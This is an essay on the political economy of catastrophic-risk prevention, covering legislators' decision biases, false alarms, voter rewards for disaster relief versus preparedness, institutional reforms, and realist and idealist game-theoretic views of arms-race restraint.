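Most of this evidence comes from students and other members of the public. Legislators might do better, because they make decisions about risk for a living and have staff to advise them. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested this by giving the same decision tasks to serving legislators and samples of citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The detailed results are in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

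| Task | Legislators | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the risky option when the outcomes were described as gains | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the risky option when the outcomes were described as losses | 80% | 71% |
| Would extend a programme that had fallen short | 84% | 71% |
| Chose the economic plan presented as current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum needed to make them wait two years instead of taking $10 million in six months | $14.31 million | $14.63 million |

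In the standard version of the gains-and-losses task, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Half of the participants read instead that 400 people will die under the first programme. The outcomes are the same, but this wording raised support for the gamble by 39 percentage points among the legislators and 35 among the citizens. Paying for prevention means accepting a certain loss, and doing nothing is a gamble, so legislators who think in terms of losses may be more inclined to do nothing. However, the probabilities in this task are much higher than that of a rare catastrophe.

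The result for the struggling programme is harder to interpret. Participants read that the government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and had got back either $450 million or $300 million. Officials now wanted another $100 million, and projected that the programme would recover both this sum and the shortfall. Among legislators, 81 per cent voted to extend the programme when it was $200 million short and 86 per cent when it was $50 million short, a difference that was not statistically significant. If past losses were driving the votes, we would expect more support at the larger shortfall. Anyone who believed this projection had a good reason to vote yes, so the gap between legislators and citizens may show only that legislators trust official projections more.

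The task about economic plans shows a stronger bias towards leaving things as they are. One plan combined 3 per cent growth with a 3 per cent deficit, and the other combined 5 per cent growth with a 5 per cent deficit. The 3 per cent plan won the support of 69 per cent of legislators when it was presented as current policy, but only 34 per cent when the 5 per cent plan was, a 35-point difference produced by the label alone. New measures against a disaster that has never happened almost always start out as the alternative to current policy.

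None of these tasks involved a very rare event, so they do not show directly that legislators underestimate catastrophes. But they make it unlikely that people stop making common errors once they win office. Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023), in *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, studied how 423 German legislators weigh one citizen's wishes against another's. The legislators' choices also largely matched the public's, although the public expected them to differ.

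### Whether politicians are especially impatient

In the waiting task, participants chose between a community centre in six months, with a guaranteed $10 million, and a better-funded one after two years, with the larger sum rising in steps from $11 million to $25 million. The average sum that persuaded participants to wait differed by only $0.32 million between legislators and citizens, well within the margin of error. The differences between countries were larger. Israeli legislators needed an average of $16.64 million to wait, and Canadian legislators needed $13.81 million. The published abstract lists "distinct future time discounting preferences" among the findings, but the averages give little support for that.

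Some participants also read about an approaching election. Legislators who did averaged $14.65 million, compared with $14.00 million for those who did not, a difference small enough to be chance. If anything, the difference was larger among legislators with safe seats, the opposite of what we would expect if they were afraid of losing.

Both groups look impatient by a treasury's standards. Asking for $14.31 million instead of $10 million to wait an extra eighteen months implies a discount rate of about 27 per cent a year. That estimate is probably too high, because people could only choose from the sums listed, and some may have doubted that the later money would arrive. The averages also exclude people who gave inconsistent answers, about 30 per cent of the legislators and half of the citizens.

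Politicians' personal impatience is a weak explanation for the neglect of distant dangers. Legislators are no more impatient than the people who elect them, and a general dislike of waiting would count against every slow project, including those that governments readily fund. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada whether to patch up a crumbling bridge for another ten years or replace it with one that would last at least sixty. Replacing it would disrupt traffic for five years. A majority chose the new bridge in each of the survey's three years, and politicians close to an election were no less likely to choose it.

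The politicians did respond to disruption that voters would notice. When Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas described the traffic delays more vividly, support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. Politicians who thought that voters focus on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose it than those who thought voters look further ahead. These results suggest that what politicians expect from voters matters more than their own patience, although the second is a correlation and a bridge is a familiar problem with a visible solution.

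### When doubting a warning is reasonable

Suspicion of warnings is sometimes justified. In 2016 *The Atlantic* reported that the average person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as to be killed on the road. As Sandman recounts, the Global Priorities Project had based this on a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change. The review had used the number as a modelling assumption, not as an estimate. The group published a correction.

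When real dangers are rare, most warnings can be false even if the experts are careful. Suppose experts investigate 1,000 possible dangers, of which 20 are real. They raise the alarm over 90 per cent of the real ones, which makes 18 correct warnings, and over 10 per cent of the other 980, which makes 98 false ones. Of the 116 warnings, 18 are correct, or about 16 per cent.

An official who dismissed every warning would therefore be right more than five times out of six. Experience would also encourage the habit, because there is an even chance that the first four warnings an official hears will all be false. The students who pressed the buttons were misled by their experience in the same way. Yet the experts' warnings are very informative, because a danger is almost eight times as likely to be real after they raise the alarm as it was before.

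Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A precaution is worthwhile, on average, if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of the danger. Suppose that each real danger would cost $100 billion and that a $5 billion programme would halve the damage. Before the warning, the programme's expected benefit is 2 per cent of $50 billion, or $1 billion, which is less than it costs. After the warning, the expected benefit rises to about $7.8 billion, so the programme is worthwhile even though the danger is probably not real. If the government acted on all 116 warnings, it would spend $580 billion, most of it on false alarms, and prevent $900 billion in damage.

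The result depends heavily on the share of suspected dangers that are real. If the share is 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, a warning is right less than 1 per cent of the time and the same programme is no longer worth buying. Nobody knows the right figure for global catastrophes, and experts disagree widely about some of them, including advanced AI. An official can judge a warning better by seeking a second opinion. If another group of experts, equally accurate and fully independent, gave the same warning, the chance that the danger was real would rise from 16 to 62 per cent. It would rise much less if the second group relied on the same data and models as the first.

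### How often warnings turn out to be false

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study by Hansen and Tickner published by the European Environment Agency, seems to contradict this arithmetic. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a danger that was not real, and accepted the claim in only four. The danger was real in about a third of the cases, and the evidence was still unsettled in another third. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, disputes that had considered only one of several harms, or measures that replaced one risk with another.

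The figure of four in 88 does not measure how often warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner started with accusations of over-regulation, most of them from a handful of books and articles, rather than a list of warnings. They also excluded false alarms that regulators had ignored, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and so left out the cases in which scepticism worked. They counted a case as a false alarm only if they had high confidence that the activity was harmless, which is difficult to establish for almost anything. Their study shows that many complaints about over-regulation are weak, but it does not support their broader conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

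One of the four cases shows how hard it is to judge a false alarm fairly. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least 40 million people. Health officials believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. Some also thought that epidemics came every eleven years, based on those of 1946, 1957 and 1968. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. The memory of 1918 and a very small sample of past epidemics had made officials too confident that the danger was real.

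On cost alone, the decision was still reasonable. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, a 7 per cent chance of an epidemic was enough to justify the spending. The haste was a weaker part of the decision. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to Hansen and Tickner, the minutes show no real discussion of this idea, though in some accounts the head of the disease control agency and a few members rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. Storing the vaccine would have risked starting vaccination too late, but 40 million people would have avoided an unnecessary injection.

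Allan Mazur's sample is closer to what an official needs, because he began with warnings. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, reports that he examined 31 publicised controversies about health hazards between 1948 and 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid, or 58 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in the example. Experts as accurate as those in the example would reach 58 per cent if about 13 per cent of the dangers they investigated were real. But Mazur's sample includes only warnings prominent enough to become national controversies. They concerned hazards such as pesticides and medicines, whose effects doctors could eventually count, and there is no comparable record for global catastrophes.

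Besides costing money, false alarms cause needless fear and, according to Mazur, damage regulators' credibility, which makes them less able to deal with the next danger. That loss of credibility isn't inevitable. Over one five-year period, 74 per cent of US tornado warnings were false alarms, yet a survey in the south-eastern states found that residents who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. However, sheltering takes only a few minutes, and people in those states have seen the damage tornadoes do.

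Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true if they appeared on their own rather than amid a wave of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These signs are rough guides because they are based on only 31 cases. They would have counted against Rachel Carson, who wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist rather than a working scientist.

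## What elections, budgets and agencies reward

Politicians who think voters care only about the short term are less willing to invest in the future. The best-known evidence that they are right about voters is Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which compares US disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. Floods and hurricanes are much smaller than global catastrophes, but they happen often enough for researchers to measure how voters respond.

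### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra separated disaster relief, such as compensation for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, and the gap widened.

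| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The preparedness column leaves out grants to fire departments, most of which were meant to prepare them for terrorist attacks. Including these grants raises the 2004 figure to $3.55, still about a twentieth of the relief figure.

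Healy and Malhotra estimated how spending affected votes by comparing each county with itself over time, adjusting for the national swing in each election and the county's previous vote. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. They detected no effect from preparedness spending.

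They then looked for the reason. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, which counts against the idea that voters fail to credit a president for a project that a successor finishes. Large projects did no better than small ones. Relief had about the same effect whether it came in the year before the election or over the previous three years, so voters were not simply forgetful.

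Relief spending won votes when it went directly to people and businesses, but not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so there is too little data to tell whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them. Voters may simply be rewarding direct payments, which makes the usual summary, that they reward relief but not preparedness, a little misleading. This is just as discouraging for anyone worried about pandemics or nuclear war, because protection against those is almost entirely a shared good.

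### How one dollar comes to save fifteen

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 of preparedness spending saves about $15 in damage. They first measured how this spending over two four-year election cycles affected damage in the next cycle. Spending 1 per cent more was associated with about 0.105 per cent less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in that next cycle.

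A levee keeps working after that, but it wears out, and money saved later is worth less. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4 per cent annual interest and 6 per cent annual depreciation, basing the depreciation rate on an estimate for manufacturing equipment. Together these reduce the value of the saving by about a third each cycle, from $5.00 in the first to $3.39 in the second and $2.30 in the third. The savings over all cycles total about $15.

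The often-repeated $15 figure is uncertain. The statistical margin of error around the 0.105 alone gives a range from about $3 to about $27. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less. Places that receive preparedness money have often just had a disaster, so their damage would have fallen anyway. Healy and Malhotra controlled for this using earlier damage, which lowered their first estimate of the effect by about a fifth. Even at $3, preparedness would be a good investment. By their own estimate, spending another $1 per person in 2000 would have cost $291 million and left Americans about $4 billion better off.

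### What voters say they want

Fifteen years later, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenged the idea that voters are to blame. Election results show only what voters rewarded, so the researchers asked people what they wanted, surveying 2,932 American adults online in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after interest in Covid-19 had faded. In 2021, 69 per cent would put prevention (which included preparedness) ahead of relief, and 20 per cent would do the opposite. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

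People can give such answers without meaning them, so Gilens and colleagues tried to test whether they did. Before defining prevention or relief, they asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30 per cent mentioned prevention and 33 per cent mentioned relief. They also gave people up to ten arguments for putting relief first. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.72 among people who had read both sides and 0.80 among those who had read only the case for prevention.

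In the most relevant test, respondents read about a governor running for re-election who had either raised spending on prevention, paying for it with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes, or left it unchanged to avoid both. They read the same about relief spending. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

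Real ballots offer some support. Gilens and colleagues found 11 measures on preparing for natural disasters that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums put forward by state legislatures over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73 per cent, so prevention probably does about as well as anything else. Supporters also choose favourable times to hold these votes. California's $4.1 billion bond for flood defences won 64 per cent of the vote in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, including 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little from it.

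### Why both findings can be true

People in the survey knew what the governor had spent because it was stated in the question. Few voters know what a real incumbent has spent on flood defences, and the news doesn't cover floods that didn't happen, so voters can want prevention and still fail to reward it.

Evidence from one federal programme suggests that voters may reward disaster preparation more when it is publicised. In the late 1990s the emergency agency FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. According to Healy and Malhotra, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote held up 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. However, FEMA chose the communities, so they may have differed from other places in ways that also affected the vote.

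Disasters give incumbents publicity for managing an emergency, which a mayor whose levee holds does not get. Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, studied US mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021. Mayors gained more than 6 percentage points when a disaster struck in the same quarter as the election, and nothing from earlier disasters.

Officials may also be wrong about what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports surveys of the American public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to voters on preparedness than on relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on the study, says legislators typically believe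 the public cares more about relief.

A good poll might change the minds of legislators who underestimate voters' support for prevention, but it would not sway those who know voters want it and expect nobody to notice whether they provide it. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, treats the problem as one of misreading voters. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of why it is needed. Meeting the last condition requires publicity, which prevention usually lacks.

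An experiment could distinguish between these accounts. Before an election, researchers could send voters in a randomly chosen half of a city's precincts an accurate record of the mayor's spending on prevention. If the mayor then did better in those precincts, the main problem would be that voters don't usually see this spending. If the mayor did no better, the survey answers would seem not to reflect how people vote. In a similar experiment, researchers could show some legislators how their own constituents feel about prevention, then track those legislators' votes on the budget.

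Another version of the leaflets should include evidence that the spending worked, because voters may doubt that prevention is effective. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in rural Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates with different records. They favoured candidates who had provided relief over those who had prepared, as American voters seem to. But they valued effective preparedness about as much as effective relief.

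Americans' support for disaster prevention also changes when they are told more about what it costs and how well it works. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans, in part about a proposed dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, and found this effect. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to their support, which is a reason to doubt that a frightening experience is enough to create lasting demand for prevention.

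### When distrust is reasonable

Voters may have good reason to be wary of a politician who wants to spend heavily on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model of voters who are fully rational but do not know a politician's motives. These voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect most of them and would punish one who spent more.

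Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that 80 per cent of mayors are honest and 20 per cent take a cut of public contracts. Honest mayors propose an expensive levee only when the town badly needs one, which is 10 per cent of the time, while dishonest mayors propose one 90 per cent of the time. Of every 100 mayors, 8 honest and 18 dishonest ones will propose a levee, so a voter who hears a proposal should think it 69 per cent likely that the mayor is dishonest. An honest mayor who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason not to propose a levee even when the town needs one.

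This theory is hard to check against election results. Incumbents who know that voters would punish extra spending avoid it, which leaves little punishment to observe. Survey support for the theory is mixed. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, people did not find the risk of misspent money an especially persuasive reason to prefer relief, and they rewarded the governor who spent more. But nothing in the question suggested that the governor might profit.

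UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory game in which students playing citizens could pay to prevent a disaster. Only the leader knew what prevention cost, and the leader could exaggerate it. Citizens contributed less when they could see that leaders stood to gain from overpayment. Talbot Andrews, a political scientist who helped run the game, suggests committing the money to a specific plan in advance. Andrews says the mayor of one Oklahoma town raised money for prevention without giving many details and was able to embezzle $4 million.

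Even honest politicians have to worry about looking foolish. In the model by Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, a leader loses office by failing to prevent a disaster, but also by taking a costly precaution that voters later learn was unnecessary. A competent leader knows how likely the disaster is. If voters judge only by results, that leader takes the precaution when the probability of disaster is above

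(1 − y) / (2 − y)

where y is the chance that voters never find out whether the precaution was needed. If they always find out, y is 0 and the leader waits until disaster is more likely than not. If they have an even chance of finding out, the leader acts once the probability passes one in three.

The formula implies that a leader facing a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe will act only if voters have no more than about a 1 per cent chance of learning whether the precaution was needed. President Ford's precautions in 1976 did not meet this condition, because everyone could see that the influenza epidemic never came.

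In this model, more sophisticated voters make things worse if they also judge the leader's competence from the decision itself. An incompetent leader does not know how great the current danger is, and so makes the same choice whatever it is. If that choice is to act, acting looks like a sign of incompetence, and no leader wants to do it. Fishman and Klunover show that in the only stable outcomes, either every leader acts or none does, whatever the danger. Real voters can judge a leader by many other things, so the effect is probably much weaker in practice.

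### Why prevention struggles inside government

Some governments do invest in the long term. Jacobs, in *Governing for the Long Term*, compared the history of pension policy in four countries and found three conditions for such investment. Leaders have to believe that they can impose a cost now and survive the next election, which is difficult when voters are inattentive. They have to trust that the predicted benefits will come. And they need institutions strong enough to hold interest groups to a bargain over time, because each group would rather shift the cost onto someone else.

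The main difficulty with catastrophic risks is predicting them. Nobody can count future engineered pandemics the way pension officials can count the workers who will retire in thirty years. But the obstacles vary. Jacobs (2016) notes in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* that democracies differ a good deal in their willingness to invest for the long term. Governments also prepare for natural hazards when their leaders have a motive and the state has the capacity to do so, according to Bussell (2025) in *Shocks and Politics*.

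Short terms of office weaken politicians' motive to prepare. Legislators are about as patient as the people who elect them, but they may leave office before a project produces benefits. By Healy and Malhotra's figures, a dollar spent on preparedness saves $15, but only about $5 of that comes in the next election cycle. A second-term president would pay the whole cost and leave all of those savings to a successor.

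Yearly budgets make it hard to finish what one government starts. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees, with completion due in 1978. Healy and Malhotra recount that the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. A project that takes decades needs money from dozens of budgets, most of them written when few people are thinking about floods. Relief is easier to fund, because Congress can pass an emergency bill while the damage is still on television.

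Some dangers have no single budget. To add up what the government spent on preparedness, Healy and Malhotra had to combine more than a dozen programmes across FEMA and the departments of Agriculture, Defense, the Interior and Justice, among others. *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, a book chapter from the early 2000s, reports that nobody had estimated the share of federal research money spent on protection against larger dangers. Terrorism was an exception after the attacks of September 2001. Spending on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism rose from $571 million in 2002 to more than $2 billion in 2003. Without a total for the other dangers, legislators could not easily notice that one of them was getting too little.

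Lobbying also favours inaction. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $50 million each and save 330 million people an average of $3 each. The public would gain almost twice as much as the companies lost. But each company would have good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save $3. The same incentive helps explain why AI companies pay for election campaigns. Disaster relief doesn't have this problem, because people who have just lost their homes are easy to identify and will ask for help.

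Prevention has professional advocates. In an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, Mendelberg points out that the United States has about 12,000 jobs for emergency management directors, mostly in state and local government. She thinks they could influence public opinion, since disaster prevention is much less partisan than climate policy. But she has heard that they wish they had more say over policy.

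### Two laws meant to change the incentives

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 addresses two of these problems, prediction and the division of work between agencies. It required the Department of Homeland Security to produce an assessment, which gives legislators a single official account of the main dangers. The act also calls for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it. These measures might help people survive a disaster, but they would not make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely.

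The act does little to change the political rewards. It does not require Congress to fund prevention, whatever the assessment finds, and it does not weaken the companies or agencies that would resist a new rule. The next assessment is not due until about 2033, after two more presidential elections, so an official who ignores the first one will probably have left before anyone writes the second. As of 2026, the act's main achievement is better information. A fair test of its influence would be whether a later budget or regulation adopted a recommendation from the assessment that officials had not already planned to carry out.

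Wales has tried to change how officials make everyday decisions. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do, and created a commissioner to represent people not yet born. The commissioner cannot veto a public body's decisions, but can review its work and make recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has a good reason not to.

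The best-known case is a motorway that the Welsh government planned to build around the city of Newport. The commissioner objected, but the inspector who held the public inquiry recommended going ahead. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road. He said that the cost was reason enough to stop, and that he would have refused even if the money had been available, because of the harm to the environment. The law may have strengthened the environmental reason, but since the cost was sufficient, the road would probably have been cancelled without the law.

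The Welsh commissioner's lack of a veto may have helped the office to last. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, with the right to examine bills and request time to prepare an opinion on them. Some members came to resent the interference, and parliament did not appoint a successor when the first commissioner's five-year term ended. The legislators whose work the commissioner slowed could let the post lapse, and people not yet born could not vote to keep it.

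## Realist and idealist views of shared technological danger

Even a government whose voters and budgets favoured prevention would have to consider its rivals. If it gives up a dangerous technology and a rival does not, it may become weaker but no safer. Realists and idealists disagree about how far states can escape this problem. Realists believe that states without a common ruler must put their own survival and power first, so they keep promises of restraint only while it serves them. Idealists believe that law, institutions and shared interests can hold states to those promises, even when one of them would gain by cheating.

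### Why realists expect states to arm

The British historian E. H. Carr made one of the founding arguments for modern realism in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), as the League of Nations was failing. He attacked the idea that all nations share an interest in peace and only need to recognise it. He thought the countries that preached this were mostly those, like Britain, that already had what they wanted, and that they mistook their own interest for the world's.

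Later realists put more weight on the situation states are in. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz blamed war on anarchy, meaning the lack of any authority above states. Democracies and dictatorships alike have to protect themselves because nobody else will.

John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) argues that groups living side by side without a higher authority worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less safe, and the neighbours arm in response. Herz called this vicious circle the security dilemma. It can arise even when nobody wants war, because weapons that one side buys for defence can look to the other like preparations for an attack.

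The decades before the First World War fit this pattern. In a footnote to *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy*, Morgenthau (1964), the best-known American realist of his day, quotes a historian on the European armies, which governments kept enlarging from 1872 to 1913. The armies' relative strength hardly changed, but the governments felt far less secure in 1913 than in 1872. The arms race was not the only reason, since rival alliances were also hardening.

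Craig explains in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that Waltz believed nuclear war would be so obviously ruinous that states with nuclear weapons would never fight each other. Waltz therefore expected the spread of these weapons to make the world more peaceful. His prediction depends on the yearly risk of nuclear war staying close to zero, which the historical record is too short to confirm.

Herz doubted that deterrence could rest on everyone behaving rationally. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he wrote that each side may know that nuclear war would be suicidal, but neither can be sure that the other will act on that knowledge. Each must therefore allow for an irrational attack, and then consider that the other side is making the same allowance. This second-guessing has no natural end, and Herz thought it would make sane calculation impossible.

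A recent war game gives some support to Herz. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, reports that teams played out a US-China war over Taiwan 15 times, and three of the games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The players knew what nuclear weapons do, and some of them still escalated. But they risked nothing themselves, and every game began with the war already under way, so three in 15 is not an estimate of the real odds.

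### The case for law and international control

Idealists accept much of this description. They conclude that if arming leaves everyone less safe, states have a common interest in rules that would let them stop. Daniel Deudney, the American political theorist whose work Craig examines, argues from history that when weapons became too powerful for existing states to protect their people, larger states took over. The Second World War overwhelmed the European powers and left the United States and the Soviet Union dominant. Even states of that size cannot protect their people from nuclear missiles, so in Deudney's view only a worldwide arrangement now can.

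Deudney opposes a world state because people would have no refuge if it turned against them. He also thinks one is unnecessary. National governments need armies and foreign policies because they have foreign rivals, and a world government would have none. States could instead create arms control institutions with limited and divided powers. Even the strongest state would come to depend on these institutions for its safety.

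Other idealists hope that attitudes will change, and that people might in time find nuclear weapons as barbaric as slavery, which was also once accepted as normal. Craig replies that people who came to reject nuclear weapons would still be free to change their minds again.

Craig's objection to Deudney's plan is about who would run it. In 1946, only the United States could have supplied most of the inspectors and the forces to punish violators, so Stalin saw international control of atomic energy as American control. Craig asks whether the United States would disarm today under a regime dominated by Russian and Chinese officials. Nuclear weapons are also small and easy to hide, so an institution able to find them all would need many of the powers of a state, which Deudney hopes to avoid.

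This is a strong argument against plans to abolish nuclear weapons, since one hidden bomb could be decisive in a disarmed world, but it is weaker against plans to limit them. If two countries may keep 1,000 missiles each, ten hidden ones make little difference, and neither country has to trust an institution with its survival. Craig's own solution is a world state that alone possesses nuclear weapons. It faces the same obstacle as Deudney's, because Craig accepts that states would reject a world state dominated by one of them.

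### Realists who came to doubt the nation-state

The realist and idealist schools overlap. In 1947 Morgenthau warned that a world state could become a "totalitarian monster". By 1960, after the arrival of the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile, he had concluded that only a world state could reliably prevent nuclear war. But according to Craig, he thought the superpowers would not accept a world government until they had settled their political conflict. In the meantime he recommended diplomacy and modest arms control.

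Critics found this baffling. The review essay *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* (2012) quotes James Speer, who in 1965 blamed "theoretical confusion". But something can be both necessary and out of reach, just as a patient who needs a transplant may have no donor. Morgenthau's fear of nuclear war is harder to reconcile with his attacks on President Eisenhower in the late 1950s for being too unwilling to risk one. Morgenthau himself thought nuclear strategy was full of such tensions, because people still thought and acted as if they lived before the bomb. Governments threatened to use force but were paralysed by the fear of having to use it, and they raced to build nuclear weapons while trying to negotiate an end to the race.

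Herz had reached a similar view by 1957, when he wrote that the sovereign nation-state had become "doubtful" as a unit of protection. In a footnote to *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, he cited an earlier version of the idea from Benjamin Franklin. After watching a balloon flight in Paris in 1783, Franklin wrote that invasion from the air might convince rulers of the folly of war, since even the most powerful could not guard a whole country against it. Aircraft did make countries harder to defend, but rulers built air forces and kept fighting. States may therefore still fail to cooperate even when it is clear that they can no longer protect their people.

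Herz called his own position "Realist Liberalism", and *Navigating the "Absolute Novum"*, an article on his work, uses this to show that labels such as "realist" fit thinkers like him badly. E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law* points out that Carr and Morgenthau also wrote extensively about global reform. Among nuclear strategists, Craig finds self-described realists who want the United States to gain superiority over every rival, and others, like Waltz, who would welcome more nuclear states. Knowing that someone is a realist is therefore not enough to predict what they would do about a dangerous technology. A more useful question is when a state that fears its rival should still hold back.

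### When restraint pays

In a simple game with illustrative numbers, two states each decide whether to restrain their work on a dangerous technology or race ahead. If both restrain, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets −2. If both race, each gets 1. Each state that races adds p to the probability of a disaster that reduces both states' payoffs by 20, so each state's expected loss from disaster is 20p if one races and 40p if both do.

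| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | −2 − 20p |
| **Race** | 4 − 20p | 1 − 40p |

If the other state shows restraint, racing is better when 4 − 20p is more than 3, which means p is below 5 per cent. If the other state races, racing is better when 1 − 40p is more than −2 − 20p, which means p is below 15 per cent. So whatever the other state does, racing is better when p is below 5 per cent and restraint is better when p is above 15 per cent. Between those values, each state does best by matching the other.

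| p | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 3.6 | −2.4 | 0.2 | Race |
| 10% | 3 | 2 | −4 | −3 | Match the other state |
| 20% | 3 | 0 | −6 | −7 | Restrain |

If the estimated risk is 20 per cent, experts only need to persuade officials that the danger is real. A government that believed the estimate would stop even if its rival did not, because its payoff would be −6 if it stopped and −7 if it continued.

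Officials who believe the 10 per cent estimate also need to know what the other side is doing. If two states can verify each other's restraint, both will hold back and get 3 each, and neither has a reason to cheat. If they cannot verify it, fear may drive both to race, and they get −3 each. This is a security dilemma, since neither state wants to race unless the other does.

At 2 per cent, persuasion and verification are not enough to prevent a race. Even a government that accepts the experts' estimate and knows for certain that its rival is holding back gains 0.6 by racing. Both states therefore race and get 0.2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. To escape it, the states would have to make racing less rewarding, for example by punishing any state that races.

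In the middle range, a greater danger reduces the need for verification. A state should restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is higher than

(3 − 20p) / 2

The certainty a state would demand is 90 per cent when p is 6 per cent, but only 10 per cent when p is 14 per cent. Craig recounts that in 1946 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating was not good enough. With these payoffs, only a state that put p at about 5 per cent or less would demand so much certainty.

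The chiefs may have feared being without the bomb much more than these payoffs reflect. If restraining alone is worth −10 instead of −2, a state facing a 10 per cent danger has to be 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, up from 50 per cent. Restraint is then the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if p is above 55 per cent. Advocates will find it much harder to persuade a government to stop on its own if its officials think that falling behind would also be a disaster.

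The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts p at 20 per cent and the other at 2 per cent, the first holds back while the second races, and the first then expects a payoff of −6 by its own estimate. Experts who convince the officials of only one country may therefore leave that country worse off than if they had convinced both, so scientists have good reason to work across borders.

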